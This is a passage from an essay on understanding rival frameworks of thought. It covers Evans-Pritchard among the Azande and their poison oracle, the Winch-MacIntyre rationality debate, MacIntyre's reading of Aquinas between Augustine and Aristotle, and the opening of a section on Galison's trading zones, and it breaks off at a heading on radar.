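If Golinski and Chang are right, Priestley could follow every step of Lavoisier's argument and still reasonably give it less weight than Kirwan did. Learning the other side's language let him find the weak point in its account of finery cinder, which Lavoisier's followers had missed, and understand Cruickshank's answer. He still had to judge how much a delicate measurement in Paris should count against what he had seen with his own equipment.

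## Evans-Pritchard among the Azande: living by another people's oracle

Kuhn learned Aristotle's physics from books, with no living Aristotelian to correct him, but the British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard had teachers who could correct him every day. In the late 1920s he spent twenty months among the Azande, a farming people who live around the divide between the Nile and the Congo and who blamed witches for most of their misfortunes. In *Some Reminiscences and Reflections on Fieldwork*, written near the end of his life, he says that he had no interest in witchcraft when he went there, but the Azande did, so he let them guide him.

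Evans-Pritchard worked without an interpreter, and he advised beginners to spend twelve hours a day on the language and to practise on everybody they met. He got Zande boys to teach him their games, and he found that once the children accepted him, their elders did too. He never used a notebook in public because he felt that it came between him and other people, so he memorised what he saw and wrote it down in his hut. His book *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) describes ideas that he thought false but had used to run his own life.

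### Why the granary fell on these people

Termites eat through the supports of an old Zande granary, and eventually it collapses. People sit under it in the heat of the day, so now and then it falls on somebody. In the chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, Evans-Pritchard says that Azande knew about the termites and the heat as well as he did. He would have called it a coincidence that the granary fell while people were under it. Azande wanted to know why it fell when those particular people were there, and they answered that a witch had caused it.

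To the Azande, a witch was an ordinary neighbour with a substance in his body that could harm people he envied or resented, sometimes without his knowing it. They used a hunting metaphor to explain how witchcraft worked alongside natural causes. When two men killed an animal, the man who speared it second got a share of the meat. If an elephant killed somebody, they called the elephant the first spear and witchcraft the second.

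Evans-Pritchard argued with the Azande about witchcraft. When a boy hit his foot on a stump in the path and the cut festered, Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said that he had been looking out for stumps, as every Zande does, and that most cuts close quickly, whereas this one had not. He was asking why he had had this bad luck, which Evans-Pritchard's account of the stump did not explain.

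A learner also had to know when not to mention witchcraft. Azande insisted that it does not make anyone lie, steal or commit adultery. Evans-Pritchard only once heard a man blame witchcraft for an offence. The man had lied to him, and everybody present laughed. If a pot cracked because the potter had left a pebble in the clay, nobody blamed a witch. A potter who had done everything properly would blame a witch if his pot cracked, though his neighbours might suspect that he had broken a taboo by having sex the night before.

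### The poison oracle

Azande identified witches by consulting oracles, and the one they trusted most used a poison called benge. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes it as a strychnine-type poison from the root of a creeper. Azande consulted it away from their homes, often at the edge of the cultivated land, to keep the matter secret and to avoid witchcraft. One man gave the poison to a fowl while another put the question to the poison. In a case of suspected adultery, the questioner would tell the poison to kill the fowl if the accused man was guilty and to spare it if he was innocent.

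They then checked the result on a second fowl, with the instruction reversed. If the first fowl had died, the questioner told the poison to confirm the verdict by sparing the second.

| First fowl | Other fowl | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent |
| Dies | Dies | None |
| Lives | Lives | None |

This is a better check than it may appear. Suppose that the question has no effect on the fowls, and that each of them dies with probability p. Then

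P(guilty) = p(1 − p)

P(innocent) = (1 − p)p

The two are equal whatever the value of p. A very strong batch of poison kills nearly every fowl and wastes many of them on void consultations, but it does not convict more people than it clears. The procedure amounts to tossing a fair coin, as long as the fowls are alike and the operator does not vary the dose.

Evans-Pritchard (1935) explains in *Witchcraft* that Azande asked the oracle whether somebody's witchcraft was making a certain person ill at the time, not whether he was a witch. They put forward only the names of people they were on bad terms with. A man who learned that the oracle had named him usually said that he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blew some water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, which closed the matter. Killing by witchcraft was more serious, and families needed a verdict from the chief's oracle before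 they could take vengeance.

The oracle sometimes failed obviously, for instance by killing both fowls. Azande then said that someone had gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo, that the poison was stale, or that witchcraft had interfered. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (Hanson, 1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's conclusion that noticing an error in one mystical idea "merely proves the correctness of another and equally mystical notion". False warnings were also hard to detect, because a man who learned that a journey would be dangerous stayed at home. When Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen if they gave the poison to a fowl without asking a question, Azande did not know or much care, and thought it would waste poison.

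### "In a kind of way I believed them"

Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his household and neighbours, and they all arranged their affairs by its verdicts. He wrote in the book that he found this "as satisfactory a way of running my home and affairs as any other". He had little choice, since nobody would go hunting or travelling with him until he produced a favourable verdict. His satisfaction is also understandable, because a household deciding when to set out on a journey may need an answer that everyone will accept more than the best one, and a fair coin that everybody trusts can supply that. The oracle would have been a worse way to choose medicines, where accuracy matters more.

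Living by the oracle affected his thinking as well as his timetable. He says in the book that he too came to react to misfortunes in terms of witchcraft, and that it was often "an effort to check this lapse into unreason". One night, walking in the garden behind his hut, he saw a bright light pass behind his servants' huts towards the homestead of a man called Tupoi. *Evans-Pritchard and the Witch* (Beach Combing, 2017) reprints the passage, in which he calls this the only time he saw "witchcraft on its path". An old relative of Tupoi died soon afterwards, which for Azande explained the light. Evans-Pritchard thought it might have been somebody carrying a handful of burning grass on his way to relieve himself.

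Decades later, students asked Evans-Pritchard whether he had accepted Zande ideas of witchcraft while he lived among the Azande. He answered that in his own culture he had rejected them, and still did, but that in theirs he had accepted them and "in a kind of way" believed them. He said he could not have talked sensibly with people about something they found obvious while appearing to think it a delusion. He added that if you have to act as though you believe, you end up believing, or half-believing, as you act.

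In 1937 Evans-Pritchard stated flatly that witches "clearly cannot exist" and treated his own reactions as lapses, while his late essay is much more indulgent towards those reactions. Forty years of reflection may explain some of the difference, as with Kuhn's story about Aristotle. In both accounts, though, his half-belief depended on living with Azande, and he did not keep it as a conviction after returning home. Tanya Luhrmann later made a much closer study of how practice influences belief, among magicians in London.

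Evans-Pritchard thought that fieldwork among the Nuer, the cattle herders he studied after the Azande, had changed him more deeply than his time with the Azande. He said he had learned more about the nature of God from the Nuer than he ever learned at home. He was a clergyman's son who had been taught that God exists, so the Nuer added to ideas he had grown up with, but he had grown up with nothing similar to Zande witchcraft. Many anthropologists think the evidence for God is no better than the evidence for witchcraft, and he asked why anyone should accept one and not the other. He could only suggest that one makes sense in his culture and the other does not, and he admitted that this answer was unsatisfactory. Cohen had a similar worry about having studied at Oxford.

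### One witch in the clan

Azande believed that a witch passes his witchcraft on to his sons, and a female witch to her daughters. They also had clans, whose members are related through the male line. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the trouble in a form he takes from the philosopher Richard Jennings:

1. All witches have witchcraft substance, and nobody else does.
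2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
3. A clan is a group of people related through the male line.
4. Man A of clan C is a witch.
5. Therefore every man in clan C is a witch.

From line 2 we can infer that A's sons and grandsons have the substance, but not that his brothers or cousins do. To include them, we have to add the premise that people get the substance only by inheritance. Then A's father must have had it, and his father before him, back to the founder of the clan, who must have passed it down to every man in the clan.

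The same reasoning can also clear everyone in a clan. Azande could open a dead man's body to look for the substance. If they find none in B, who also belongs to clan C, then B's father had none, because B would have inherited it. By the same steps, the founder had none, and neither does anyone else in the clan. So if a clan has one proven witch and one member whose post-mortem found no substance, the reasoning implies both that every member is a witch and that none is.

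Evans-Pritchard reported that Azande saw the sense of the argument but did not accept its conclusion. In practice they suspected only a witch's close relatives on his father's side, which limits the inheritance in line 2. Some said that a man could have the witchcraft substance but that it could be "cool", or inactive, which contradicts line 1. A family might also admit that one of its members was a witch but declare him a bastard, which removed him from the clan and so denies line 4. Any of these would block the argument, but Azande never settled on one as the official answer. Evans-Pritchard thought that they had no theoretical interest in the question and that they never had to answer it when they acted on the belief. Nobody asked the oracle whether a man was a witch, so nobody had to work out who else must be one.

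### Winch on the European's mistake

The British philosopher Peter Winch, in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), agreed with Evans-Pritchard that Azande were not irrational. He objected to Evans-Pritchard's further claim that scientific ideas agree with reality and Zande ideas do not. In science, the phrase "agree with reality" gets its meaning from the ways scientists check ideas. Someone who uses it to judge between science and another way of life is assuming that science's checks are the right ones, which was the point in dispute. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) points out that Winch's complaint was that Evans-Pritchard had taken his own standpoint for a neutral one, not simply that he disagreed with the Azande.

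Winch held that in every society, people's beliefs must be open to checking against something independent of the people who hold them. But what counts as real, and as a check on a belief, depends on how people use the relevant words, so anyone who wants to know this has to learn how they live.

He then turned to the clan of witches. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had imagined a game that one player can always win by a simple trick. Once somebody points out the trick, people stop regarding the game as a game. But Azande who heard about the contradiction in their beliefs went on as before. Winch concluded that they had never treated witchcraft as a theory from which to draw every consequence, and that it was the European, "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go", who had misunderstood.

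Winch suggested that Zande magic was closer to Christian prayer than to farming technique. A Zande who performs a rite for his crops also weeds them, and the rite helps him accept that they may fail anyway. Europeans have to broaden their own idea of what it makes sense to do before they can understand this. Kuhn later gave historians similar advice about old science, but he never suggested that they had to stop calling Aristotle's physics false.

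### MacIntyre, Horton and Lukes reply

Winch's essay became the focus of Bryan Wilson's collection *Rationality* (1970), and Overing's *Introduction* traces the later British debate to that volume. MacIntyre, whose own theory of traditions came later, compared a believer such as King James VI of Scotland, who says there are witches, with a modern sceptic who says there are none. If we have translated the king correctly, the sceptic is denying what he asserts. So if we understand the Azande well enough to report their beliefs in English, we can also contradict them. MacIntyre added that what counts as a good reason within a way of life can change, as it did when people in Scotland gave up their belief in witchcraft.

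Kuhn would say that we can understand people we cannot translate, which weakens MacIntyre's version of the argument. Sankey's version survives, because it holds that two statements can conflict as long as they are about the same things. A Zande who said that his neighbour's ill will was keeping his son sick was talking about the same neighbour and the same boy as a doctor who blamed an infection and denied that the neighbour was involved.

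Robin Horton, an anthropologist who worked in Nigeria, attacked Winch's comparison with prayer. He argued in 1967 that African religious ideas serve much the same purpose as scientific theories, because they connect many everyday events to a few hidden causes. He thought people in traditional societies differed from scientists mainly in knowing of no alternative to their framework, so that doubting it meant facing chaos. The case of the collapsed granary supports Horton, since Azande wanted to know why it had fallen on those people and what they could do about it. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) similarly argues that philosophers have failed to recognise how secular such societies can be. But Azande were poor theorists. They could not say how witchcraft killed people, and Evans-Pritchard found that they had feelings about it more than ideas.

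Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, argued that some standards cannot vary. If a people did not generally treat a statement and its denial as incompatible, we could never find out what they believed, because nothing they said would rule anything out. He thought Winch had a point about other standards, such as what counts as good evidence for an illness, which do depend on context. Lukes's later *Synopsis of Winch* quotes Winch's own description of the problem as making foreign institutions intelligible "in our terms". Doing that requires some standards in common with the people being studied.

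Lukes's argument is the hardest of the three to answer, but it shows less than it seems to. It requires Azande to mostly avoid contradicting themselves, which they did, but not to work out every consequence of a belief about heredity that they rarely used.

### Whether there is a Zande logic

Other philosophers thought that Azande might have been reasoning by different rules. Cooper, whose 1975 paper French discusses, used a logic in which a statement can be true (1), false (0) or indeterminate (½). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had used it to handle awkward statements in quantum mechanics. If Azande thought nobody could ever test whether sons always inherit witchcraft, they could treat the claim as indeterminate, and the contradiction would disappear. Cooper took their indifference to the puzzle as a sign that they treated the claim this way.

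Salmon replied in 1978 that Cooper had confused claims that nobody can test directly, of which science has plenty, with claims that nobody can test at all. She also showed that the indifference could not mean what he thought. In this logic the denial of a statement with value p has the value 1 − p, and joining two statements with "and" gives the lower of their values. So "all Azande are witches and not all Azande are witches" has the value

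min(p, 1 − p)

which is ½ only if p is ½. But Azande did not regard it as indeterminate whether all of them were witches. They had clean post-mortems to prove that some were not, which makes p equal to 0 and the whole sentence false, as it is in ordinary logic.

Salmon and later Triplett thought that Azande were simply inferring that one of the premises must be wrong, because together they lead to the absurd result that the whole clan are witches. Jennings, in *Zande Logic and Western Logic*, thought this imposed Western logic on them. He held that a society's logic consists of the patterns of thought it selects from those to which people are naturally inclined, and that Azande had selected different ones, which produced no contradiction. He dismissed the talk of "cool" witchcraft as the reactions of individuals rather than established Zande thought.

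The excuse about bastards is strong evidence against Jennings. The family argues that witchcraft is inherited and that they have none, so the witch cannot be related to them. This is ordinary logic, and it uses the inheritance rule, the supposed source of the contradiction. French prefers to say that Azande treated their beliefs as partly true, like scientists working with a theory they know is inconsistent. French may be right about their attitude, but the family's argument doesn't depend on it.

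### Competence without belief, and room for criticism

Evans-Pritchard claimed that he "had no difficulty in using Zande notions as Azande themselves use them". If so, he became fluent without converting, since he half-believed their ideas while living among them but still said that witches do not exist. Most of the evidence for his fluency is his own testimony. Azande did travel with him, argue with him and consult oracles alongside him, which they probably would not have done if he had kept getting their ideas wrong. But he relied mostly on two servants and two paid informants, who had reasons to be patient with him in a country under British rule. Even friends pretended to know nothing when he asked about their secret societies.

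The system Evans-Pritchard became fluent in may also have been tidier than the one the Azande used. He admitted that no Zande could have analysed Zande doctrine as he did. Geschiere, in *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, contrasts the book's orderly explanatory system with the uncertainty and disorder that recent researchers emphasise, and suggests that anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's day were keen to show that other cultures were coherent. This may partly explain the inheritance puzzle, which arises only if sons always inherit witchcraft from their fathers. A Zande who said that they do may have meant it loosely, as we do when we say that sons get their height from their fathers.

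Winch was therefore probably right that the clan of witches is a bad objection. If he thought that all such objections fail in the same way, he was wrong, because Evans-Pritchard's 1935 paper contains a much better one. A man dies, and his family makes magic to kill the witch who did it. Someone else in the neighbourhood dies, and the oracles declare that the magic has killed him. His own family believes that a witch killed him, and also makes magic in revenge. The first family therefore considers him a murderer while his own considers him a murder victim, but families kept their vengeance secret, so they did not compare stories.

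Azande could not have dismissed this as a European's obsession, because they cared a great deal about killing the right person. Evans-Pritchard could see it without a foreign standard, but he had to know what each family asked the oracles and did afterwards, which he had learned by living there.

Evans-Pritchard thought it useless to reason against the belief, because it was "perfectly coherent" and people had to act on it every day. He expected it to weaken only when institutions such as the oracles did. Bruno Braak, who did fieldwork in the area more recently, found people passing on rumours about a Facebook page where you could find a man to send bees to your enemy.

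## Thomas Aquinas in MacIntyre's account: at home in two traditions

Evans-Pritchard never found a satisfactory reason for accepting God and rejecting witches. Alasdair MacIntyre, Winch's critic in the dispute over the Azande, thought that a person fluent in two ways of thinking could sometimes find a reason to prefer one. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he argued that one may have failed by its own standards, and the other may be able to explain the failure. His main example was Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Italian friar who had studied both Augustine's theology and Aristotle's philosophy.

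MacIntyre himself grew up between two cultures. In the interview *Nietzsche or Aristotle?* he describes an education in "two antagonistic systems of belief", one from Gaelic-speaking farmers, fishermen and storytellers, and the other from people who thought Gaelic a waste of time for a boy with examinations to pass. He was later a Marxist, and *The Limits of Liberalism* quotes a commentator who found the number of beliefs he had embraced more remarkable than the number he had doubted. He joined the Catholic Church in his fifties, and said that Aquinas's philosophy had convinced him while he was trying to talk his students out of it.

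### A second first language

MacIntyre held that anyone who wants to understand a rival tradition has to learn its language as a "second first language". Children learn their first language while learning what the people around them do, admire and find ridiculous. A tourist with a phrase book can ask for a room but won't understand the landlady's joke about it. A reader of translations understands more, but the translator has chosen which of the reader's own concepts to use, and ideas with no counterpart among them are left out or put in footnotes. MacIntyre took it as a sign of real competence that a speaker can use a familiar word in a sentence nobody has taught her and other speakers will find it apt.

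Place names show what a translation can lose. The philosopher of mathematics David Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, retells an example from an essay MacIntyre published in 1985. In the Ireland of 1700, Irish speakers called a certain place Doire Columcille, St Columba's oak grove, and English settlers called it Londonderry. The Irish name referred to a place that had kept its identity since the saint's grove of 546. The English name referred to a settlement founded in the seventeenth century, and using it took for granted that the settlement was legitimate. The two communities also disagreed about the land, which the English thought they had acquired from nobody and the Irish thought had been seized, since it could never be private property.

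A translator who writes "Londonderry" for "Doire Columcille" identifies the right place but takes the settlers' side. Someone who speaks both languages as first languages can see this. MacIntyre thought people who speak only one of them usually cannot, because they have no way of noticing what their own language leaves out. Kuhn had also said that people can learn what they cannot translate, but MacIntyre wanted the bilingual person to be able to judge between the two sides as well.

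### Traditions and their crises

For MacIntyre, a tradition of enquiry is "an argument extended through time". Its members share some basic agreements, which they define and revise by answering outside critics and by arguing among themselves about what the agreements mean. One of his examples was Judaism, which is partly a long argument about what it is to be a Jew. A tradition is therefore a framework with a history, and its members argue about that history too. *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) lists the four traditions that MacIntyre's 1988 book examines: the Aristotelian, the Augustinian, a Scottish blend of Calvinism and Renaissance Aristotelianism, and liberalism. MacIntyre thought liberalism was a tradition like the others, although liberals tend to present their principles as ones that any reasonable person would accept.

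An epistemological crisis begins when people can no longer trust the way they have been interpreting events. MacIntyre introduced the idea in a 1977 essay, reprinted as *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (2006), which begins with ordinary misfortunes. A man who thought his employers valued him highly suddenly loses his job. Someone falls out of love and cannot understand how she was so wrong about the other person. Evidence that had seemed to point one way now fits rival interpretations equally well. Hamlet has this trouble on a larger scale. He comes home from university with too many ways to interpret what has happened at court. It might be an old story of revenge or a modern struggle for power, and until he knows which, he cannot tell what would count as evidence.

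A new belief is not enough to end such a crisis, because someone who has been badly wrong has reason to distrust her judgement about the new belief too. She also needs to understand how a sensible person could have held the old one. Even then, MacIntyre thought, the most she can claim to have is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far". He contrasted Hamlet with Jane Austen's Emma, who finds that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position, adopts Mr Knightley's view and never suspects that it might also need correcting. He thought most philosophers had made Emma's mistake. Descartes, for example, claimed to doubt everything and start again, but he never doubted his ability to reason in Latin and French. MacIntyre called this project "contextless doubt", a phrase Ramos takes up in *Tradition as "Bearer of Reason" in Alasdair MacIntyre's Moral Inquiry*, and thought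 nobody could carry it out.

For a tradition in crisis, the 1988 book sets three conditions. The new view must:

1. solve the problems that had become intractable;
2. explain why the old view could not solve them;
3. keep enough of the old view for both to belong to one continuous history.

The second condition is the most demanding. People can often meet the first by adding an exception to the old view, but they will not know why the problem arose or whether to expect another. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* compares a tradition's progress to a flight of steps rather than a ramp. Each stage differs from the one before, but people at that stage can see how the tradition reached it.

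### Aquinas between Augustine and Aristotle

Aquinas began his studies around 1239 at the new university of Naples, where he could hear lectures on Aristotle's natural philosophy when church authorities had banned them in Paris. He then joined the Dominican friars and studied under Albert the Great, who set out to explain Aristotle on Aristotle's own terms. Aquinas's training in theology was Augustinian, and its standard textbook, Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, quoted Augustine far more than any other author.

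By MacIntyre's own standard, Aquinas is an awkward example of someone learning a second first language, because he knew little or no Greek and read Aristotle in Latin translations. MacIntyre would answer that a language can grow. Translators and commentators had spent more than a century adding Aristotelian terms to scholarly Latin, and Aquinas learned them from teachers who argued in them daily.

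The two traditions disagreed about how people know anything. Augustine's followers held that the human mind is too weak to grasp unchanging truths unless God illuminates it. Aristotle held that people naturally form general concepts from what they see and hear. Newly translated Aristotelian science was a difficulty for the Augustinians because it explained animals, weather and the heavens without mentioning illumination. If all firm knowledge depends on God's light, it is hard even to ask how much people can know by their natural powers, and an Augustinian who had not learned Aristotle's vocabulary was unlikely to ask.

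In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas answered that the mind's natural power to form concepts from experience is itself a share in God's light. People therefore know things in that light much as they see things in sunlight, without looking at the sun. This fits MacIntyre's conditions rather well, because it makes room for the sciences and keeps Augustine's language of illumination. Aquinas even explained how Augustine came to his view, saying that he had been steeped in the Platonists and had taken from them whatever seemed compatible with the faith.

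Aristotle had difficulty explaining deliberate wrongdoing. He thought that bad people have mistaken ideas of what is good, usually because of a bad upbringing, and that people who act against their better judgement are like drunks reciting poetry without understanding it. Augustine remembered stealing pears when he was sixteen. He had better ones at home and threw most of the stolen ones to the pigs, and he insisted that he knew the theft was wrong and had enjoyed it for that reason. Aristotle could explain this only by ignorance or a bad upbringing. MacIntyre argued that Aristotle lacked Augustine's idea of the will, which can turn away from a good that the mind sees clearly. Aquinas combined the two views. He kept Aristotle's principle that everyone who chooses is aiming at some good, and added that a person can knowingly choose a lesser good and accept the loss of a greater one.

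The argument about happiness goes furthest, because it uses Aristotle's own premises. Aristotle said that happiness must be complete, lacking nothing, and hard to lose. Aquinas considered candidates including wealth, honour, power, pleasure and even philosophical contemplation, and found that none meets this standard, since illness, bad luck and death can take them all away. Aristotle also held that nature does nothing in vain, so Aquinas reasoned that a natural human desire must be capable of fulfilment. He concluded that people can be fulfilled only after this life, by seeing God, which is what Augustine had said about the restless heart.

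Aristotle noticed the gap and said that we can call people happy only in the way that human beings can be. Aquinas remarked on how much difficulty this problem had caused such brilliant minds. On MacIntyre's reading, an Aristotelian could feel the difficulty but not state it properly, because he had no concept of a greater happiness that earthly happiness fell short of.

Some independent evidence suggests that Aquinas was fluent in the Aristotelian tradition. In 1270 he wrote against Parisian teachers who believed, following the Muslim philosopher Averroes, that all human beings share a single intellect. He promised to rely on the philosophers' own arguments and words rather than on the documents of the faith, and he spent much of the treatise on what Aristotle's text says. After he died in 1274, the masters of the arts faculty, who were the professional Aristotelians of Paris, wrote to the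 Dominicans to ask for his bones and his unfinished philosophical works.

### How a tradition can lose

Aquinas kept a great deal of both traditions, but sometimes people in a failing tradition find the answer in a rival one and cannot absorb it into their own. MacIntyre says that the condition of continuity then lapses, and that they ought to admit the rival is superior. In his example from physics, late medieval scholars thought a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has put a force into it, but they could not turn this idea into a consistent theory of falling bodies and planets. Galileo and Newton produced a consistent theory, which also explains why the medieval scholars got stuck. They were looking for something that keeps a stone moving, when only a change in its motion needs a cause. A medieval physicist who learned the new theory could see that this was a good explanation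 by the standards he already had.

This is how MacIntyre hoped to avoid relativism. A relativist argues that if all standards of reasoning belong to some tradition, no tradition can be rationally better than another. MacIntyre replied that this argument assumes every tradition always passes its own tests. Kirwan, for example, could see without a neutral judge that his theory of phlogiston had failed one of its own tests.

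MacIntyre rejected the suggestion that people can treat traditions as lenses, trying on each in turn without believing any of them. Each tradition claims to be true, he argued, so a person who doesn't take that claim seriously has not entered it. *Beyond Relativism* compares him with the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that enquiry needs no aim beyond justifying our beliefs to one another. It argues that MacIntyre is less open to the charge of relativism because he kept truth as the goal of enquiry. If beliefs are supposed to fit the world, a whole community can agree and still be wrong.

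### Whether the standards are neutral after all

Solving problems, explaining failures and avoiding contradictions look very much like standards that apply to everybody. If so, MacIntyre is relying on the neutral standards he claimed to do without. He conceded part of this. Rival traditions all give some authority to logic, he wrote, or they could not disagree in the way they do, but what they share is "insufficient to resolve those disagreements". His conditions require a view to solve its problems, but each tradition decides what its problems are and what would count as solving them.

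The reply works for physics, but the argument about happiness leaves an Aristotelian room to disagree. He can accept that nature does nothing in vain but deny that the principle covers a wish for unending happiness, since Aristotle used it mainly to explain things like why animals have the organs they have. He can also say without contradiction that human beings are mortal and should want what mortals can get. He would find the argument decisive only if he already took the restless heart as seriously as Augustine did, so Aquinas has shown at most that Aristotle's ethics has a weak point.

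The conditions also favour traditions whose members care about inconsistency and write down their arguments. Azande families never compared their stories of vengeance, so no crisis arose. MacIntyre's theory offers a way to judge between the physicists of 1300 and 1700, and perhaps between philosophers, but it is less help with a community that is content to leave its problems alone.

Peña (2019), in *Alasdair Agonistes*, also objects that a scheme can be superior to its rival without being correct. MacIntyre could agree, since he claimed only that the superior scheme was the best account so far. But then his argument establishes only that Aquinas did better than two particular opponents, not that he was right about God.

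### MacIntyre's Aquinas and the historians'

If Aquinas answered the failures of both traditions by their own standards, one would expect members of both to have noticed, but many Augustinians did not. In 1277, three years after his death, the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, and the archbishop of Canterbury condemned a further list at Oxford. Historians disagree about how far the Paris list was aimed at Aquinas. Soon afterwards a Franciscan, William de la Mare, compiled a list of corrections to his works, and the Franciscan order restricted the reading of the *Summa* to those who had the corrections to hand. John Pecham, a Franciscan who had taught theology in Paris alongside Aquinas, complained in 1285 that the new teaching was doing its best to destroy what Augustine had said about the unchanging light. Pecham knew the Augustinian tradition very well, and he didn't think Aquinas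 had preserved it.

MacIntyre knew that Aquinas had lost in the short run. As Lutz recounts, MacIntyre's later book *God, Philosophy, Universities* (2009) describes how the condemnations and the influence of the Franciscans left Aquinas at the margins, while John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham set the questions for the generations that followed. MacIntyre attributed this largely to accidents of history, and thought that a tradition can decline while its leading members believe they are improving it. That is certainly possible, but it also means that the judgment "defeated by its own standards" comes from a Thomist writing seven centuries later, and a follower of Scotus could tell the same story with Scotus as the winner.

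Some historians doubt that Aquinas had two distinct traditions to combine. Fernand Van Steenberghen argued that there was no Augustinian school of philosophy in Paris before about 1270. In his view, theologians there, including the leading Franciscan, Bonaventure, already used a good deal of Aristotle mixed with Platonism, and Pecham's party put together a self-conscious Augustinianism in reaction to Aquinas. Étienne Gilson disagreed, and saw Bonaventure as a real Augustinian who understood Aristotle and rejected him. If Van Steenberghen is right, one of MacIntyre's rival traditions is partly a product of the controversy that Aquinas caused. Aquinas could still have used Aristotle to correct Augustine, but he would be less like a bilingual person and more like the best of many scholars working in a mixed language.

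The political theorist Janet Coleman raised a different objection in 1994. She argued that Aquinas would not have recognised MacIntyre's description of reason as belonging to particular traditions, because he believed that all human beings share the same power of reason and the same first principles. MacIntyre can answer that Aquinas's method was better than Aquinas's own account of it, but this is an awkward answer for MacIntyre to give because he calls himself a Thomist.

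### People with fragments

Hardly anyone today grows up inside a single coherent tradition, as MacIntyre himself said. In a passage reproduced in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us*, he says that many of us learn to think with "an amalgam of social and cultural fragments", some Puritan, Catholic or Jewish and others from the Enlightenment and liberalism. Such a person has no first language in MacIntyre's sense, so it is unclear what would count as a second first language for her.

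He replied that she may come across a coherent statement of some tradition and recognise it as what she had half believed all along. She can then test it by asking whether it explains her confusions better than she can. This is a reasonable start, but the feeling of recognition is poor evidence, and it is exactly the experience that would have worried Cohen about his year at Oxford. A person with enough fragments of different traditions could probably recognise herself in several of them and settle on whichever she met first.

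It is also hard to say where one tradition stops and the next begins. Peña compares the problem with classification in biology, and argues that anyone who divides up the history of ideas is already relying on some scheme for dividing it. The choice of boundary affects the verdict, since the Aristotelian tradition repaired itself if Aquinas belongs to it and lost if he does not. MacIntyre could say that the members' own arguments about who belongs settle the boundary, but people in the thirteenth century were fighting over who belonged.

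### Fluent in both, with neither in crisis

MacIntyre's conditions can guide a bilingual person when one of her traditions is failing. They do not help the Irishman of 1700, who can speak as a native in both communities and sees neither failing by its own standards. MacIntyre expected him to be drawn to relativism, because every standard he might use to choose between the communities belongs to one of them. In *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant*, Chopra (2016), a philosopher and bilingual immigrant, says that this describes him and admits that relativist ideas attract him for reasons that are not purely intellectual.

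MacIntyre denied that modern English gives such a person a way to settle the dispute. Corfield explains that we can translate both the Irish and the English view of Derry into a language only if it presupposes very little, and a language that presupposes so little gives us no way to decide between them. Corfield compares such a language with set theory, in which mathematicians can rewrite almost any piece of mathematics and check that it is correct, without learning whether it was worth doing.

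His own example is a Chinese mathematician of 1600 who knows the classical texts and then learns Euclid from Jesuit missionaries. Something close to this happened when Xu Guangqi, a Chinese official, translated the first six books of Euclid with the Jesuit Matteo Ricci in 1607. Xu came to think that the old Chinese rules for right-angled triangles were sound but that the reasons for them had been lost, and he wrote a short book that used Euclid to supply them. Chinese mathematics had not broken down, and its rules still gave the right answers, but Xu could see a gap in it that someone who had learned only the rules might never have noticed. So a bilingual person may not have to wait for a crisis, because learning the second language can show her a problem in the first. She will still have to decide whether the problem is real or only seems so by the standards of the second.

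When no such problem turns up, MacIntyre advises people to stay, since someone whose tradition is in good order has no reason to leave it. He accepted that two traditions might go on for a long time with neither able to defeat the other. He also thought that people should be ready "to accept, and indeed to welcome, a possible future defeat" by a tradition they may not yet understand. This is good advice for someone who belongs to one tradition and is learning another, but it doesn't settle what the Irishman should do, since he belongs to both and has to use some name for the town whenever he mentions it.

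## Radar physicists and engineers: cooperation through a limited shared language

MacIntyre's Irishman took a side whenever he named his town. Peter Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, argued in *Image and Logic* (1997) that people with different frameworks can often avoid such choices, because they can agree on what to do with a thing without agreeing on what it is. The book is a history of the instruments that physicists use to detect particles. Galison used the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups with different theories cooperate through a limited shared language.

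Galison came to this idea through a problem with Kuhn. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics have their own journals and conferences, and they often disagree about what exists and what counts as proof. Galison had hoped that these divisions would explain why physics is so stable, since experimenters can carry on with familiar instruments while the theory changes. But Kuhn treated the divisions as signs of separate communities with incommensurable beliefs. Galison (2010) recalls in *Trading with the Enemy* that he wanted something like a New England stone wall and got plywood that was coming apart. If Kuhn was right, the three groups should hardly have been able to talk to each other.

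Anthropologists had studied people who trade without sharing a world view. Galison, in *Trading Zone*, describes peasants in southern Colombia who hid a peso note in their hand while a priest baptised a baby. They believed that the note was baptised instead of the child, and that it would come back to its owner after he spent it, bringing other notes with it. The landowner who ran the shop thought of money as capital, but he and the peasants could still agree on the price of eggs.

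### Pidgins and creoles

A pidgin is a simplified language that people put together from two or more others to trade or work, and nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. It usually has a small vocabulary, a fixed word order and few word endings. If children grow up speaking it, it expands to cover everything people need to say, and linguists call the result a creole. In linguistics, "interlanguage" usually means the version of a foreign language that a learner speaks on the way to fluency, with its own regular mistakes, but Galison uses the word for any language between groups, from a jargon of a few shared terms up to a creole.

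His favourite example is Police Motu. The Motu of Papua New Guinea made a simplified form of their language to trade pots and seafood for game. When the British arrived, their police, many of whom were not Motu, picked up the simplified form and extended it for use in colonial rule. The people they arrested were often men of high standing in their villages, such as headhunters, who learned it in prison and gave it some prestige when they went home.

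### Building radar in room 4-133

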